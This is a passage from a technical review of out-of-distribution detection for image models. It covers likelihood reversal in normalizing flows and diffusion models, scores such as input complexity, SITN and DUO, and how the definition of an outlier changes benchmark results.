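Wang and colleagues also fitted a plain Gaussian distribution to CIFAR-10. Using its likelihood to separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.02, meaning that house numbers almost always received the higher likelihood. This reversal can therefore occur without a deep network. Their white-noise test, applied to the same Gaussian, gave an AUROC of 0.95. They take this as support for the typical-set explanation. But a Gaussian is a poor model of photographs, so the result does not show that house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images.

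### Errors in the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that house numbers have zero density under the true distribution, and that the densities the models assign them are wrong. A model can make this mistake and still be almost perfect by other measures. Suppose the training distribution consists of a million equally likely images, and 10,000 other images never occur in it. A model that spreads 1% of its probability evenly over those 10,000 gives each of them 10⁻⁶ and leaves each ID image with 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. Every outlier scores higher than every ID image, so the AUROC is 0. Yet 99% of the images the model generates belong to the training distribution, and its average log-likelihood on ID data is only about 0.01 lower than under the true distribution.

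The same arithmetic can account for the gap of 10^994. In 3,072 dimensions, a region 0.47 times as wide in every direction has about 10^−1007 of the volume. Even if its density were 10^994 times as high, it would hold about one ten-trillionth of the probability, so the model would almost never generate an image from it. The fact that the model generates no house numbers is therefore consistent with both explanations.

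Zhang and colleagues also object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. When a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, all heads is the most likely single sequence, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75 heads. Replacing one of those with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, so the typical set's small size and high probability cannot be the reason for calling all heads an outlier. They argue that when the typicality test works, it does so by flagging suspiciously high likelihoods, which corrects a known error in the models.

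The definition of an outlier partly determines which explanation can be right. If the inlier and outlier distributions have disjoint supports, as they do for new classes when every image has one correct class, only an error in the model can give an outlier a high likelihood. If the supports overlap, as the input-distribution definition allows, a correct model can also do so, as in the example with variance 1/4.

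Wang and colleagues showed how hard it is to judge a model by its scores on outliers. They treated a VAE as the true distribution, trained two other models on 80,000 of its samples, and made outliers by setting half of the VAE's code to zero. These outliers had a higher true density than the ID images. One of the trained models, an energy-based one, gave outliers and ID images heavily overlapping scores. It therefore looked less prone to the reversal, but it was less accurate about the true density.

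### Local pixel correlations

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) attributes the model's error to what flows learn. The paper first proves that maximum likelihood cannot prevent the reversal by itself. For any bounded density and any finite set of outliers, there is another density that matches it on every training image and is arbitrarily high on the outliers. Which of these densities training produces depends on the design of the network.

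GLOW and similar flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some pixel values, x_keep, unchanged and transforms the rest:

y = (x_change + t(x_keep)) · exp(s(x_keep)).

The functions t and s are neural networks that take only x_keep as input. The volume term rises with s, but a large s also increases the magnitude of y, which lowers the Gaussian term unless x_change + t is close to zero. The likelihood is therefore high when −t accurately predicts the pixels in x_change. For a prediction error e, the best scale is 1/|e|, which makes the contribution to log p(x) equal to −log|e| plus a constant. Halving the error adds one bit per pixel value. In this simplified picture, the reversal of 1.075 bits means that the errors on house numbers are slightly less than half as large as those on CIFAR-10 photographs.

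Usually x_keep and x_change alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so the network can predict each hidden pixel in any smooth image from its neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained only on images of clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. Digits and house numbers contain large areas of one colour, which makes them easier to predict than the training images.

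Hiding a whole half of the image did not stop this. A flow cannot infer the top half of an unfamiliar digit from the bottom half, but its later layers still reproduced the top half almost perfectly. An earlier layer had encoded the top half into the values of the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it.

If these shortcuts cause the reversal, blocking them should reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues first tried a pattern of hidden regions that makes information pass through three layers before it can return to the same part of the image. They also tried a layer inside s and t too narrow to carry every pixel. Both changes gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits. When the model was trained on CelebA, they narrowed the gap, but house numbers still had a slightly higher likelihood than CelebA images.

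A larger change was to train the flow on the features of an ImageNet classifier instead of on pixels. The AUROC was then close to 100% for flows trained on CelebA or SVHN, and 73% for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. This shows that the same kind of flow can detect outliers when its inputs describe what an image contains. But the detector then depended on a classifier trained with labels.

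These experiments are the most direct evidence about the cause because they test the effect of changing the suspected mechanism. They cover only flows with coupling layers. The Gaussian model of Wang and colleagues suggests that the explanation extends beyond these flows, since it contains only pixel averages and correlations, yet its reversal was among the strongest.

### Corrections to the likelihood

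Several methods keep the likelihood but compare it with a second quantity. Ren and colleagues, whose work on bacterial DNA appeared earlier, subtract the log-likelihood of a background model:

log p(x) − log p_background(x).

The background model has the same design but learns from randomly altered training inputs. The alterations destroy most of the meaningful content but leave general statistics, such as large plain areas. The effects of these statistics roughly cancel in the subtraction. A low result indicates an outlier.

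Serrà and colleagues correct for how simple an input is. If b(x) is the model's bits per dimension and c(x) is the size of the image, also in bits per dimension, after compression with a format such as PNG, the score is

S(x) = b(x) − c(x),

and a high score indicates an outlier. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 5.5 as a PNG file, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3.4. The model alone puts the house number ahead, but the scores are −2.0 and −1.0, so the detector ranks it as the outlier.

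Xiao and colleagues measure likelihood regret:

log p_θ(x)(x) − log p_θ(x).

Here θ stands for the trained parameters and θ(x) for parameters adjusted to fit the single input x. If the model already fits x well, the adjustment improves the fit only slightly, so a large improvement indicates an outlier. The method needs no background data, but it has to run an optimisation for every input.

The background model and the compressor are stand-ins for the outlier distribution q in the ratio p(x)/q(x), so each works for outliers that resemble it. Wang and colleagues tested several scores on single images with autoregressive models, and the AUROCs show this dependence:

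| Training data | Outliers | Likelihood | Typicality-style test | Complexity | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The complexity score relies on misleading outliers being simpler than the training data. Wang and colleagues ran another test with artificial images, in which the outliers were slightly more complex, and the score failed completely with an autoregressive model.

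### Testing the noise behind an image

In recent flows, a network learns a velocity at every point, and following these velocities continuously transforms random noise into an image. Running the process backwards turns an image into noise. Without computing a likelihood, SITN, the method in *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026), checks whether the noise recovered from an image looks like random noise.

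For an ID image and a perfect flow, z consists of independent draws from a standard Gaussian. A 32 × 32 colour image supplies 3,072 of them, enough to test a single image. SITN uses the Anderson–Darling statistic to compare the spread of the values with the Gaussian curve. It also divides the standard deviation of the power spectrum of z by its mean. That ratio is about 1 for pure noise and higher when z contains repeating patterns. SITN converts each statistic to its rank among ID images held back for calibration and uses the larger rank as the score:

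S(x) = max(F_AD(x), F_CV(x)).

An image is suspicious if it fails either check. Calibrating on ID images controls the false alarm rate even if the flow is inaccurate, but an inaccurate flow will miss more outliers.

Bomatter and colleagues compared SITN with older scores computed from the same flows:

| Training data | Outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
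| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

The reversal persists in these newer models, and SITN largely removes it. SITN's weakest result is 0.671, for CelebA against CIFAR-10. The complexity score's 0.077 for CelebA against house numbers is hard to reconcile with the 1.00 that Wang and colleagues measured for the same pair, especially since the plain likelihood did about equally badly in both studies. The studies used different kinds of model and may have prepared the images differently, but nobody has established which difference matters.

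SITN averaged an AUROC of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 photographs altered by blur, snow, compression and other corruptions, compared with 0.59 for likelihood and 0.69 for typicality. Its lowest score, 0.60, was for changes in contrast. The altered photographs still show CIFAR-10 classes, so flagging them is a success only under the input-distribution definition.

SITN has a related fault. Its flow does not fully turn large plain backgrounds into noise, even in CIFAR-10 images, so SITN gives some ordinary photographs very high outlier scores. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's design is the cause.

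### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to recover a clean image from a noisy one. An obvious way to detect outliers is to add noise to an input, let the model remove it, and flag the input if the result is far from the original. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show that this reconstruction error can be lower for outliers than for in-distribution inputs, the same reversal that occurs with likelihood.

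The average error on outliers minus the average error on ID inputs is provably the sum of two terms. The first is the difference in error between the two groups when each is denoised by an ideal model trained on that group, and it is negative when outliers are intrinsically easier to denoise. The second is the extra error from using the ID model on outliers, which is never negative. Outliers have the lower average error when the first term is negative enough to outweigh the second.

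A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose ID inputs are either −1 or +1 with equal probability, every outlier is 0, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 1. The ideal denoiser often cannot tell which ID value it started from, so it predicts a value between the two, close to the outlier's true value. The average squared error is 0.45 for ID inputs and 0.39 for outliers, although the detector needs outliers to have the larger error.

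The denoiser's uncertainty is still higher on average for outliers. The variance of the possible clean values, given the noisy one, averages 0.45 for ID inputs and 0.61 for outliers. This variance is proportional to how sharply the denoiser's output changes when its input changes slightly, so a detector can measure it by perturbing the input. The difference nearly vanishes with much more noise. At a noise standard deviation of 3, the variances are 0.90 for ID inputs and 0.91 for outliers.

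DUO measures this sensitivity inside the network, at an intermediate layer, because later layers can cancel useful differences. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how the layer's features respond, and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of the responses' covariance matrix. It uses low to intermediate noise, where the signal is stronger. After scaling both scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on ID data, it combines them:

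S(x) = γ · z_R(x) + (1 − γ) · z_J(x),

where z_R is the reconstruction score, z_J is the sensitivity score, and a rule based on ID data sets the weight γ.

Across 12 pairs of datasets drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, DUO had an average AUROC of 0.897. The next best method, EigenScore, averaged 0.838 and took 9.48 seconds per image, compared with 0.28 for DUO. DDPM-OOD, an earlier diffusion method based on reconstruction, averaged 0.817. DUO reached 0.986 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but its results on similar datasets were uneven. It scored 0.876 with CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, but only 0.657 with the two swapped. For CIFAR-100 against CelebA it scored 0.544, barely better than chance, while an older method, DiffPath, scored 0.887.

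DUO's figures are higher than SITN's on five of the six pairs that both papers cover, and equal on the sixth. This does not show that DUO is better, because how images are prepared can greatly change a detector's score. Bomatter and colleagues cite a test in which DiffPath separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images, and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging an image blurs it, and the detector was probably responding to the blur.

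### Why p(x) is not the probability of being an outlier

Li and colleagues object to density-based detection even when the density model is perfect. They argue that a detector should estimate p(OOD|x), the probability that x is an outlier. This probability depends on the ratio q(x)/p(x), so knowing p(x) alone is not enough.

Density, unlike the ratio, also depends on how the inputs are measured. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they all have the same density. If someone records their squares instead, the density at an original value of x becomes 1/(2x), and small values look more typical than large ones even though the inputs are the same. Zhang and colleagues reply that an input with zero density keeps zero density under any such change, so the problem disappears when the ID and OOD supports are disjoint and the model is perfect.

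Li and colleagues illustrate their objection with ID data from N(0, 1) and outliers from N(2, 1), two bell curves of the same width whose centres are 2 apart. The true density p(x) ranks inputs by their distance from 0. It therefore treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although outliers are common near 2 and very rare near −2. For an ID input X and an outlier Y, the AUROC is the probability that |X| < |Y|, which is the same as

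(Y − X)(Y + X) > 0.

Both factors follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent. Each is positive with probability Φ(√2) = 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The product is positive when both factors have the same sign, so

AUROC = 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855.

The best ranking uses the ratio q(x)/p(x). Here its logarithm is 2x − 2, so larger values of x are always more suspicious. The AUROC is then the probability that X < Y, which is 0.921.

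A model N(μ, 1) with the wrong centre can therefore beat the true one. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model fits the ID data ever more badly, but its ranking approaches the best one. The same calculation for outliers on the other side shows what the wrong model gives up:

| Model of the ID data | Outliers from N(2, 1) | Outliers from N(−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), the true density | 0.855 | 0.855 |
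| N(−1, 1) | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| N(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.919 |
| N(μ, 1) as μ → −∞ | 0.921 | 0.079 |

If outliers come equally from both sides, q(x)/p(x) increases with the distance from 0, and the true density gives the best possible ranking. The example therefore shows what a detector loses by ignoring information about the outliers, but not that a detector without that information could use a better score than p(x).

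Li and colleagues found the same conflict in larger models. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's features in an ImageNet classifier, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with a trivial one. As they did so, the fit to ID data got worse but detection steadily improved. Among flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, those with better likelihoods were not reliably better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. They also found that the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator, could fail badly as an outlier score, which fits Javid and colleagues' analysis of reconstruction error.

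The newer methods remove much of the reversal, but they do not estimate p(OOD|x) either. In the example with two bell curves, the ID data are already Gaussian, so a perfect flow leaves the inputs unchanged (z = x). For a single number, SITN's Anderson–Darling statistic depends only on the distance from 0, so its AUROC is 0.855, the same as for the density. However, SITN avoids the volume term, the part of a flow's likelihood that changes with how the inputs are measured.

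DUO has a similar limit. The best weight γ depends on how far outliers shift each of its two scores, which cannot be determined from ID data. To choose the layer, DUO uses rotated and flipped training images as stand-in outliers. These images keep their original classes, so they favour layers that respond to a change in the input distribution, which may not be the layers that respond to new classes. The older corrections by Ren et al. and Serrà et al. come closer in form to what Li et al. ask for. They put an explicit stand-in for q into a ratio, but that stand-in may be wrong.

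Another response is to measure several likelihoods instead of one. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this with a probabilistic circuit, a model built from many small distributions over parts of the input. The method records the likelihood under many parts of the circuit and compares a batch's averages with the values expected for ID data. On tabular data and handwritten digits, it detected outliers better than the overall likelihood did. An outlier distribution can still go undetected if it matches every recorded average, but this is harder than matching one. Because the method works on batches, it cannot decide whether a single input is an outlier.

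## How the definition changes the test

Testing a detector requires labels that show which test inputs it should flag. The two definitions give different labels for the same set of images, so a detector's test results can change even though its scores and threshold stay the same.

### One detector, three results

Suppose a researcher fixes a detector's threshold and tests it on 300 images. It flags 5 of 100 ordinary photographs of the training classes, 80 of 100 sketches of those classes, and 40 of 100 photographs of new classes. The results depend on how the researcher counts the sketches:

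| Definition | Sketches count as | Outliers caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-distribution | Outliers | 120 of 200 (60%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 120 of 125 (96%) |
| Label-disjoint | ID inputs | 40 of 100 (40%) | 85 of 200 (42.5%) | 40 of 125 (32%) |
| Label-disjoint | Left out | 40 of 100 (40%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 45 (89%) |

Most label-disjoint tests work like the last row. They draw ID inputs from the same source as the training data and outliers from new classes, so they contain nothing like the sketches. The results in the last row would be the same whether the detector flagged every sketch or none.

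The definition can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a second detector flags 5 ordinary photographs, 10 sketches and 70 photographs of new classes. Under the input-distribution definition, the first detector is better because it catches 60% of outliers and the second catches 40%, with equal false alarm rates. Under the label-disjoint definition with sketches as ID inputs, the second detector is far better. It catches 70% of outliers with a false alarm rate of 7.5%, while the first catches 40% with a false alarm rate of 42.5%.

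With metrics such as FPR95, the ID inputs also determine the threshold. If sketches count as ID, the detector must accept 95% of the 200 ordinary photographs and sketches, so it can flag only 10 of them. The first detector flags 85, so the researcher has to loosen its threshold a great deal, and it will then probably catch far fewer than 40 of the new-class photographs.

The 60% in the first row also averages two very different rates, so it depends on the mix of outliers. With 300 sketches instead of 100, the same detector would catch 280 of 400 outliers, or 70%. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the rates for the three groups separately, which also lets readers apply either definition.

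### Other differences between protocols

Studies of classifier-based and density-based detectors also differ in ways that have little to do with the definition of an outlier, such as their use of labels. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, point out that labels might give classifier-based detectors an advantage. They add that those detectors don't generally work for unlabelled data, or for tasks such as predicting the next frame of a video. Labels affect what a detector can learn, but they don't change which test images are outliers. The test needs labels only to confirm that the outliers' classes are new.

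Access to example outliers matters more. Outlier exposure and HOOD train on them, and ODIN uses them for tuning. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), which removes this step, the original method tests 21 sizes of image adjustment on an even mix of ID images and outliers. It repeats the search for every outlier dataset, so each published result comes from a detector tuned to the kind of outlier it is tested on. By contrast, *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) trains its models on ID images alone in most of its experiments.

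A third difference is whether a paper reports classification accuracy. Training a classifier to detect outliers can make it worse at its main task, as Li and colleagues found for outlier exposure on blurred images. A separate density model avoids this problem because it leaves the classifier unchanged. The main results for HOOD include FPR95, AUROC and AUPR but no classification accuracy, so they don't show whether its training lowers accuracy.

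The ratio of ID inputs to outliers also varies. Lin and colleagues follow the outlier exposure paper in using five ID images per outlier, while Xiao and colleagues compare 1,000 random images from each dataset in their first experiments. In the worked example without sketches, raising the number of ordinary photographs from 100 to 500 would raise false alarms from 5 to 25. The share of flags that are correct would fall from 89% to 62% (40 of 65).

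Testing in batches makes a much larger difference. On single images, the detector caught 40% of outliers and falsely flagged 5% of ordinary images. Suppose the researcher groups the photographs into batches of ten, each entirely ordinary or entirely from new classes, and flags a batch if the detector flags at least three of its images. If the detector's errors are independent, this method catches 83% of outlier batches and falsely flags 1.2% of ordinary ones. Results from a batch method, such as the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues, are therefore not comparable with results on single images.

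### Where the protocols coincide

Lin and colleagues compared HOOD only with classifier-based detectors. They explain that generative models "have completely different evaluation protocols and the OOD definition". The generative papers they cite for that definition are those of Serrà, Xiao and Wang, each with colleagues, and the tests in those papers can be compared with the tests of ODIN, outlier exposure and HOOD:

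| Work | Training images | Outliers include | Metrics | Example outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues (ODIN) | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, scenes, noise | FPR95, AUROC, AUPR | For tuning |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (outlier exposure) | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and others | SVHN, CIFAR-100, textures, scenes | FPR95, AUROC, AUPR | For training |
| Lin and colleagues (HOOD) | CIFAR-100, Places365, TinyImageNet | SVHN, CIFAR-10, textures, scenes | FPR95, AUROC, AUPR | For training, real or artificial |
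| Serrà and colleagues | CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST | SVHN, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, noise | AUROC | None |
| Xiao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST | SVHN, MNIST | AUROC, AUPR, FPR80 | None |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CelebA, TinyImageNet | SVHN, CIFAR-10, CelebA | AUROC | None |

FPR80 is like FPR95 but uses the threshold that gives an 80% true positive rate.

The protocols overlap a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues and all three generative papers test CIFAR-10 against SVHN and report AUROC. SVHN's house numbers are outliers under both definitions, so the correct labels are the same. Hendrycks and colleagues also apply outlier exposure to generative models on this pair to reduce the likelihood reversal. HOOD's tests also use SVHN, with CIFAR-100 as the training data. All three generative papers score single images, so the problem with batches does not arise.

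Differences in access to outliers don't justify leaving out generative models either. Lin and colleagues put detectors that train on real outliers in the same table as detectors that use none, and marked the difference in a column. They also re-ran every baseline, so they could have trained a generative model on CIFAR-100 and tested it on the same five sets of outliers.

Some of the generative tests do not fit the label-disjoint definition. Wang and colleagues train on TinyImageNet and use CIFAR-10 as outliers, but both collections contain cats, dogs and frogs. They also train on CelebA, a collection of faces with no object classes for an outlier to differ from. But another of their tests, with CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, is stricter than usual. They removed vehicles and all animals except insects from CIFAR-100, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues kept all 100 classes.

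Even when two papers use the same pair of datasets, smaller choices can affect the results. Serrà and colleagues take their ID scores from the training images rather than from images held back for testing. A model may fit its training images especially well, which makes anything else look more like an outlier. As a check, they treated CIFAR-10's own test images as outliers, where the ideal AUROC is 0.5:

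| Outliers for a model trained on CIFAR-10 | Complexity score with GLOW | Complexity score with PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.950 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.736 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.618 | 0.514 |

With PixelCNN++, the score separates CIFAR-100 only slightly better than it separates CIFAR-10 test images from the training images. With GLOW, part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 probably reflects the difference between training and unseen images rather than between classes. Wang and colleagues measured 0.86 for SVHN, compared with 0.929 in the table, using a similar score and the same type of model. The choice of ID images and the choice of image compressor, which also affects the score, may each explain some of that gap.

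The choice of outliers has an even larger effect. The plain likelihood of GLOW trained on CIFAR-10 has an AUROC of 0.001 for handwritten digits, 0.609 for traffic signs and 1.000 for random noise. All three types of outlier satisfy both definitions, so a researcher could make the same detector look useless or perfect by choosing among them.

Lin and colleagues' reason therefore applies to batch tests and to pairs such as TinyImageNet and CIFAR-10, but not to most of the measurements in the three generative papers. The discriminative and generative families define an outlier differently but use largely the same test images.

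### Should a detector reject only new classes?

Many researchers think a detector should flag only images from new classes. A classifier can never label these images correctly, so rejecting them never loses a correct answer. But a classifier trained to recognize cats might correctly label a sketch of a cat, so these researchers would rather improve the classifier than reject the sketch.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that this view is inadequate for high-risk uses such as medicine. A change in appearance can hide or distort the evidence a classifier needs, even if the correct label is one of the training classes. If ink covers part of a skin lesion, for example, the image may no longer show whether the lesion is malignant. The classifier may still give a confident answer, but a doctor should not rely on it,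 even if it is right by chance. Developers also cannot expect to collect training images of every mark or object that might appear in a clinic, partly because of privacy rules.

Anthony and colleagues do not want to reject every changed image. They accept that changes range from harmless to disabling, with no agreed line between the two. For their experiments, they chose which kinds of image to count as outliers. Most of these kinds show familiar classes with an unfamiliar object or mark.

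### The Invisible Gorilla study

The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later research found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching. Anthony and colleagues tested whether detectors also find an unfamiliar object more easily when it resembles the part of the image that matters for the classifier's task.

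In their main experiment, the researchers trained classifiers to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, using only photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. The outliers were photographs with ink or a colour chart. The researchers sorted these by whether their colour was similar to the reddish brown of the lesions, then tested 40 detectors.

Most detectors did better on colours similar to those in the training data, contrary to the usual assumption that outliers become harder to detect as they get more like that data. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 77.0% for red ink and 63.6% for green, purple and black ink. Across ink and colour charts, the average gap was 7.1 percentage points for detectors that use features from inside the network and 1.5 for those that use its outputs or final features.

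Photographs with red ink might differ from the others in some way besides colour. To check this, Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts and changed nothing else in the photographs. Mahalanobis distance scored 96.1% on charts recoloured to match the lesions and 93.8% on charts recoloured black, so some of the effect comes from colour.

An experiment on chest X-rays gives the best evidence that the classifier's task matters. The classifier was trained to detect enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the outliers were X-rays with a small square added at a random position. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was on average 6.31% lower for dark squares than for bright ones. The researchers then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers. This time, AUROC was 4.28% lower for bright squares than for dark ones.

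This probably happens because Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in the artefacts' colour lie mostly along such directions, so a large change in colour can add little to the score. When they removed the five directions most sensitive to colour, the AUROC rose from 63.6% to 75.8% for dissimilar ink and from 77.0% to 77.5% for similar ink. Removing ten lowered both below 60%. The method also needs example outliers, because the researchers used photographs of colour charts to find the directions. For one other detector, XOOD-M, it made results worse on both kinds of ink.

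The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 22 photographs had red ink alone, and the tests on metal nuts used eight images of each ink colour. The "similar" and "dissimilar" inks were almost equally far from the metal's colour (40.9 and 45.1 units), and the paper is inconsistent about which ink is the similar one. Anthony and colleagues also report each detector at its best setting, which a developer could not identify without the outliers. They acknowledge that the effect disappears or reverses at some layers of the network. The X-ray experiment is less open to these objections because it used 1,282 test images and the researchers changed the brightness of the hearts directly.

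The interpretation of these results also depends on the definition. A lesion with ink on it is still malignant or benign, so under the label-disjoint definition it is an ID input. An ideal detector would not separate inked lesions from other lesions, so its AUROC would be 50%. By that standard, Mahalanobis distance handles black ink better than red ink because it raises fewer false alarms for black ink.

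Under the label-disjoint definition, the same kind of mark can be an outlier in one application and not in another, depending on the classifier's classes. In the study's tests on pills, the classifier sorts pills by type of defect, such as a crack or a scratch, so Anthony and colleagues count ink on a pill as a new class. Ink on skin is a covariate shift because the skin classifier's labels have nothing to do with ink.

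Anthony and colleagues argue that detectors should flag ink on skin. In support, they report that classification accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink. These falls are large enough to matter in a clinic. But the classifier was still right about many of these photographs, and a detector that rejected all of them would lose those correct answers.

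### Rejecting whatever the classifier gets wrong

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose deciding image by image. If f(x) is the classifier's label for an image x, and y is the correct label, the answer key is

accept x if f(x) = y; reject x if f(x) ≠ y.

The detector should therefore reject every image from a new class, because f(x) is always wrong on them. It should accept sketches that the classifier gets right and reject the rest. It should also reject ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong, even though these are not outliers under either definition.

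In the worked example, suppose the classifier correctly labels 90 of the 100 ordinary photographs and 50 of the 100 sketches. The detector should then flag the classifier's 160 mistakes, which are 10 ordinary photographs, 50 sketches and all 100 photographs of new classes. Suppose its 125 flags include 4 of the misclassified ordinary photographs, 45 of the misclassified sketches and, as before, 40 photographs of new classes. It then catches 89 of the 160 mistakes, or 56%. Its other 36 flags are false alarms, which is 26% of the 140 images that the classifier got right.

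Averly and Chao's main argument is that accepting all changed images and rejecting all of them are both wasteful. They tested two ImageNet classifiers on images that show ImageNet classes but come from other sources. One was an ordinary ResNet50, and the other was a version of CLIP, which learned from a much more varied collection of images. The detector used the maximum softmax probability, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images:

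| Test images | ResNet50: correct | ResNet50: accepted | CLIP: correct | CLIP: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs collected like ImageNet | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| Art and other renditions | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| Photographs chosen because a classifier failed on them | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

Accepting every sketch would leave ResNet50 with 76% wrong answers. Rejecting every rendition would cost CLIP its correct answers on 61% of them.

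The table also shows that tests based on the input-distribution definition can make a better classifier look worse. CLIP recognises renditions better than ResNet50 does, but the detector accepts more of them with CLIP. A larger CLIP model labelled 87.7% of the renditions correctly, and the detector accepted 96.1% of all the renditions. Under the input-distribution definition, the detector failed almost completely, even though the model labelled most of the accepted images correctly.

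Results are more consistent when detectors are scored on how well they find the classifier's mistakes. The better a classifier was on changed images, the better detectors generally were at separating its correct answers from its mistakes. Among the five detectors tested, the maximum softmax probability, the oldest, was generally best at finding mistakes on both ordinary and changed images. This fits how the softmax score works, since it measures confidence in the label, and the test is how well a detector can tell whether the label is correct. No detector was consistently best on new classes.

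Averly and Chao also set the threshold differently, requiring the detector to accept 95% of correctly classified ID images instead of 95% of all ID images. Misclassified images tend to have lower scores, so leaving them out allows a stricter threshold. All five detectors then accepted fewer images from new classes. They also rejected more ID images, but the classifier had misclassified most of these.

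Anthony and colleagues' point about lucky guesses is a serious objection to this approach. A classifier that guesses between malignant and benign will be right about half the time, and under Averly and Chao's key, the detector should accept those correct guesses. Accepting them does no harm for the test images, but nothing in the images justified the answers, so similar guesses might be wrong on the next batch.

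The key also changes whenever the classifier does. Suppose a developer improves the classifier in the worked example so that it gets 90 sketches right instead of 50, and the detector is a separate density model whose flags stay the same. At most 10 of its 80 flags on sketches can now be correct. If nothing changes for ordinary photographs, the detector's false alarm rate rises from 26% to at least 39%, because it now flags at least 71 of the 180 correctly labelled images. This is the right result for a developer with one system, because the detector has become less useful to that system, but it makes the numbers hard to interpret for a researcher who wants to compare detectors across many classifiers.

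This approach also needs a classifier and correct labels for the test images, so researchers cannot use it to test a density-based detector on unlabelled data, where there are no predictions to check. It also doesn't cover cases where people want to detect a change in the inputs even though the system still works, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did with noisy speech recordings.

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that nobody can verify that a category is new to a large vision-language model. They define an outlier as a pair of an image and one object in it, where the object is either marginal to the scene or unusual in form. The same street photograph could be ordinary when paired with "car" and an outlier when paired with a half-hidden bottle in the corner. To select about 40,000 pairs, they use several models to measure how well each object's name matches the image, then have people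 check the results. This is close to labelling by failure, since it picks out objects that models recognise poorly. Unlike Averly and Chao's labels, however, these stay the same for every model tested.

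## Tests that separate new classes from changed appearance

Most tests of new-class detection take the ID images from one dataset and the outliers from another. The outliers belong to new classes, but they usually also differ in resolution, framing and lighting. Suppose the ID images are cats and dogs from one camera and the outliers are airplanes from another. A detector that responded only to the camera would reach an AUROC of 1, so a high score does not establish that a detector can detect new classes. The same detector would also flag every cat photographed with the second camera.

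Some pairs of datasets differ in cruder ways. When building the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues excluded two outlier sets used in the original tests of ODIN, because obvious artefacts in the images make detection trivial. For each ID dataset, they included at least one outlier set from the same source, such as CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10.

### Contamination

Taking outliers from the same source as the training data creates another problem, contamination, in which some outlier images show training classes. The classes of ImageNet-1K, the usual large training set, are all in ImageNet-21K, and researchers often take outliers from the remaining classes. The class names come from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so a remaining class can be a broader or narrower version of a training class.

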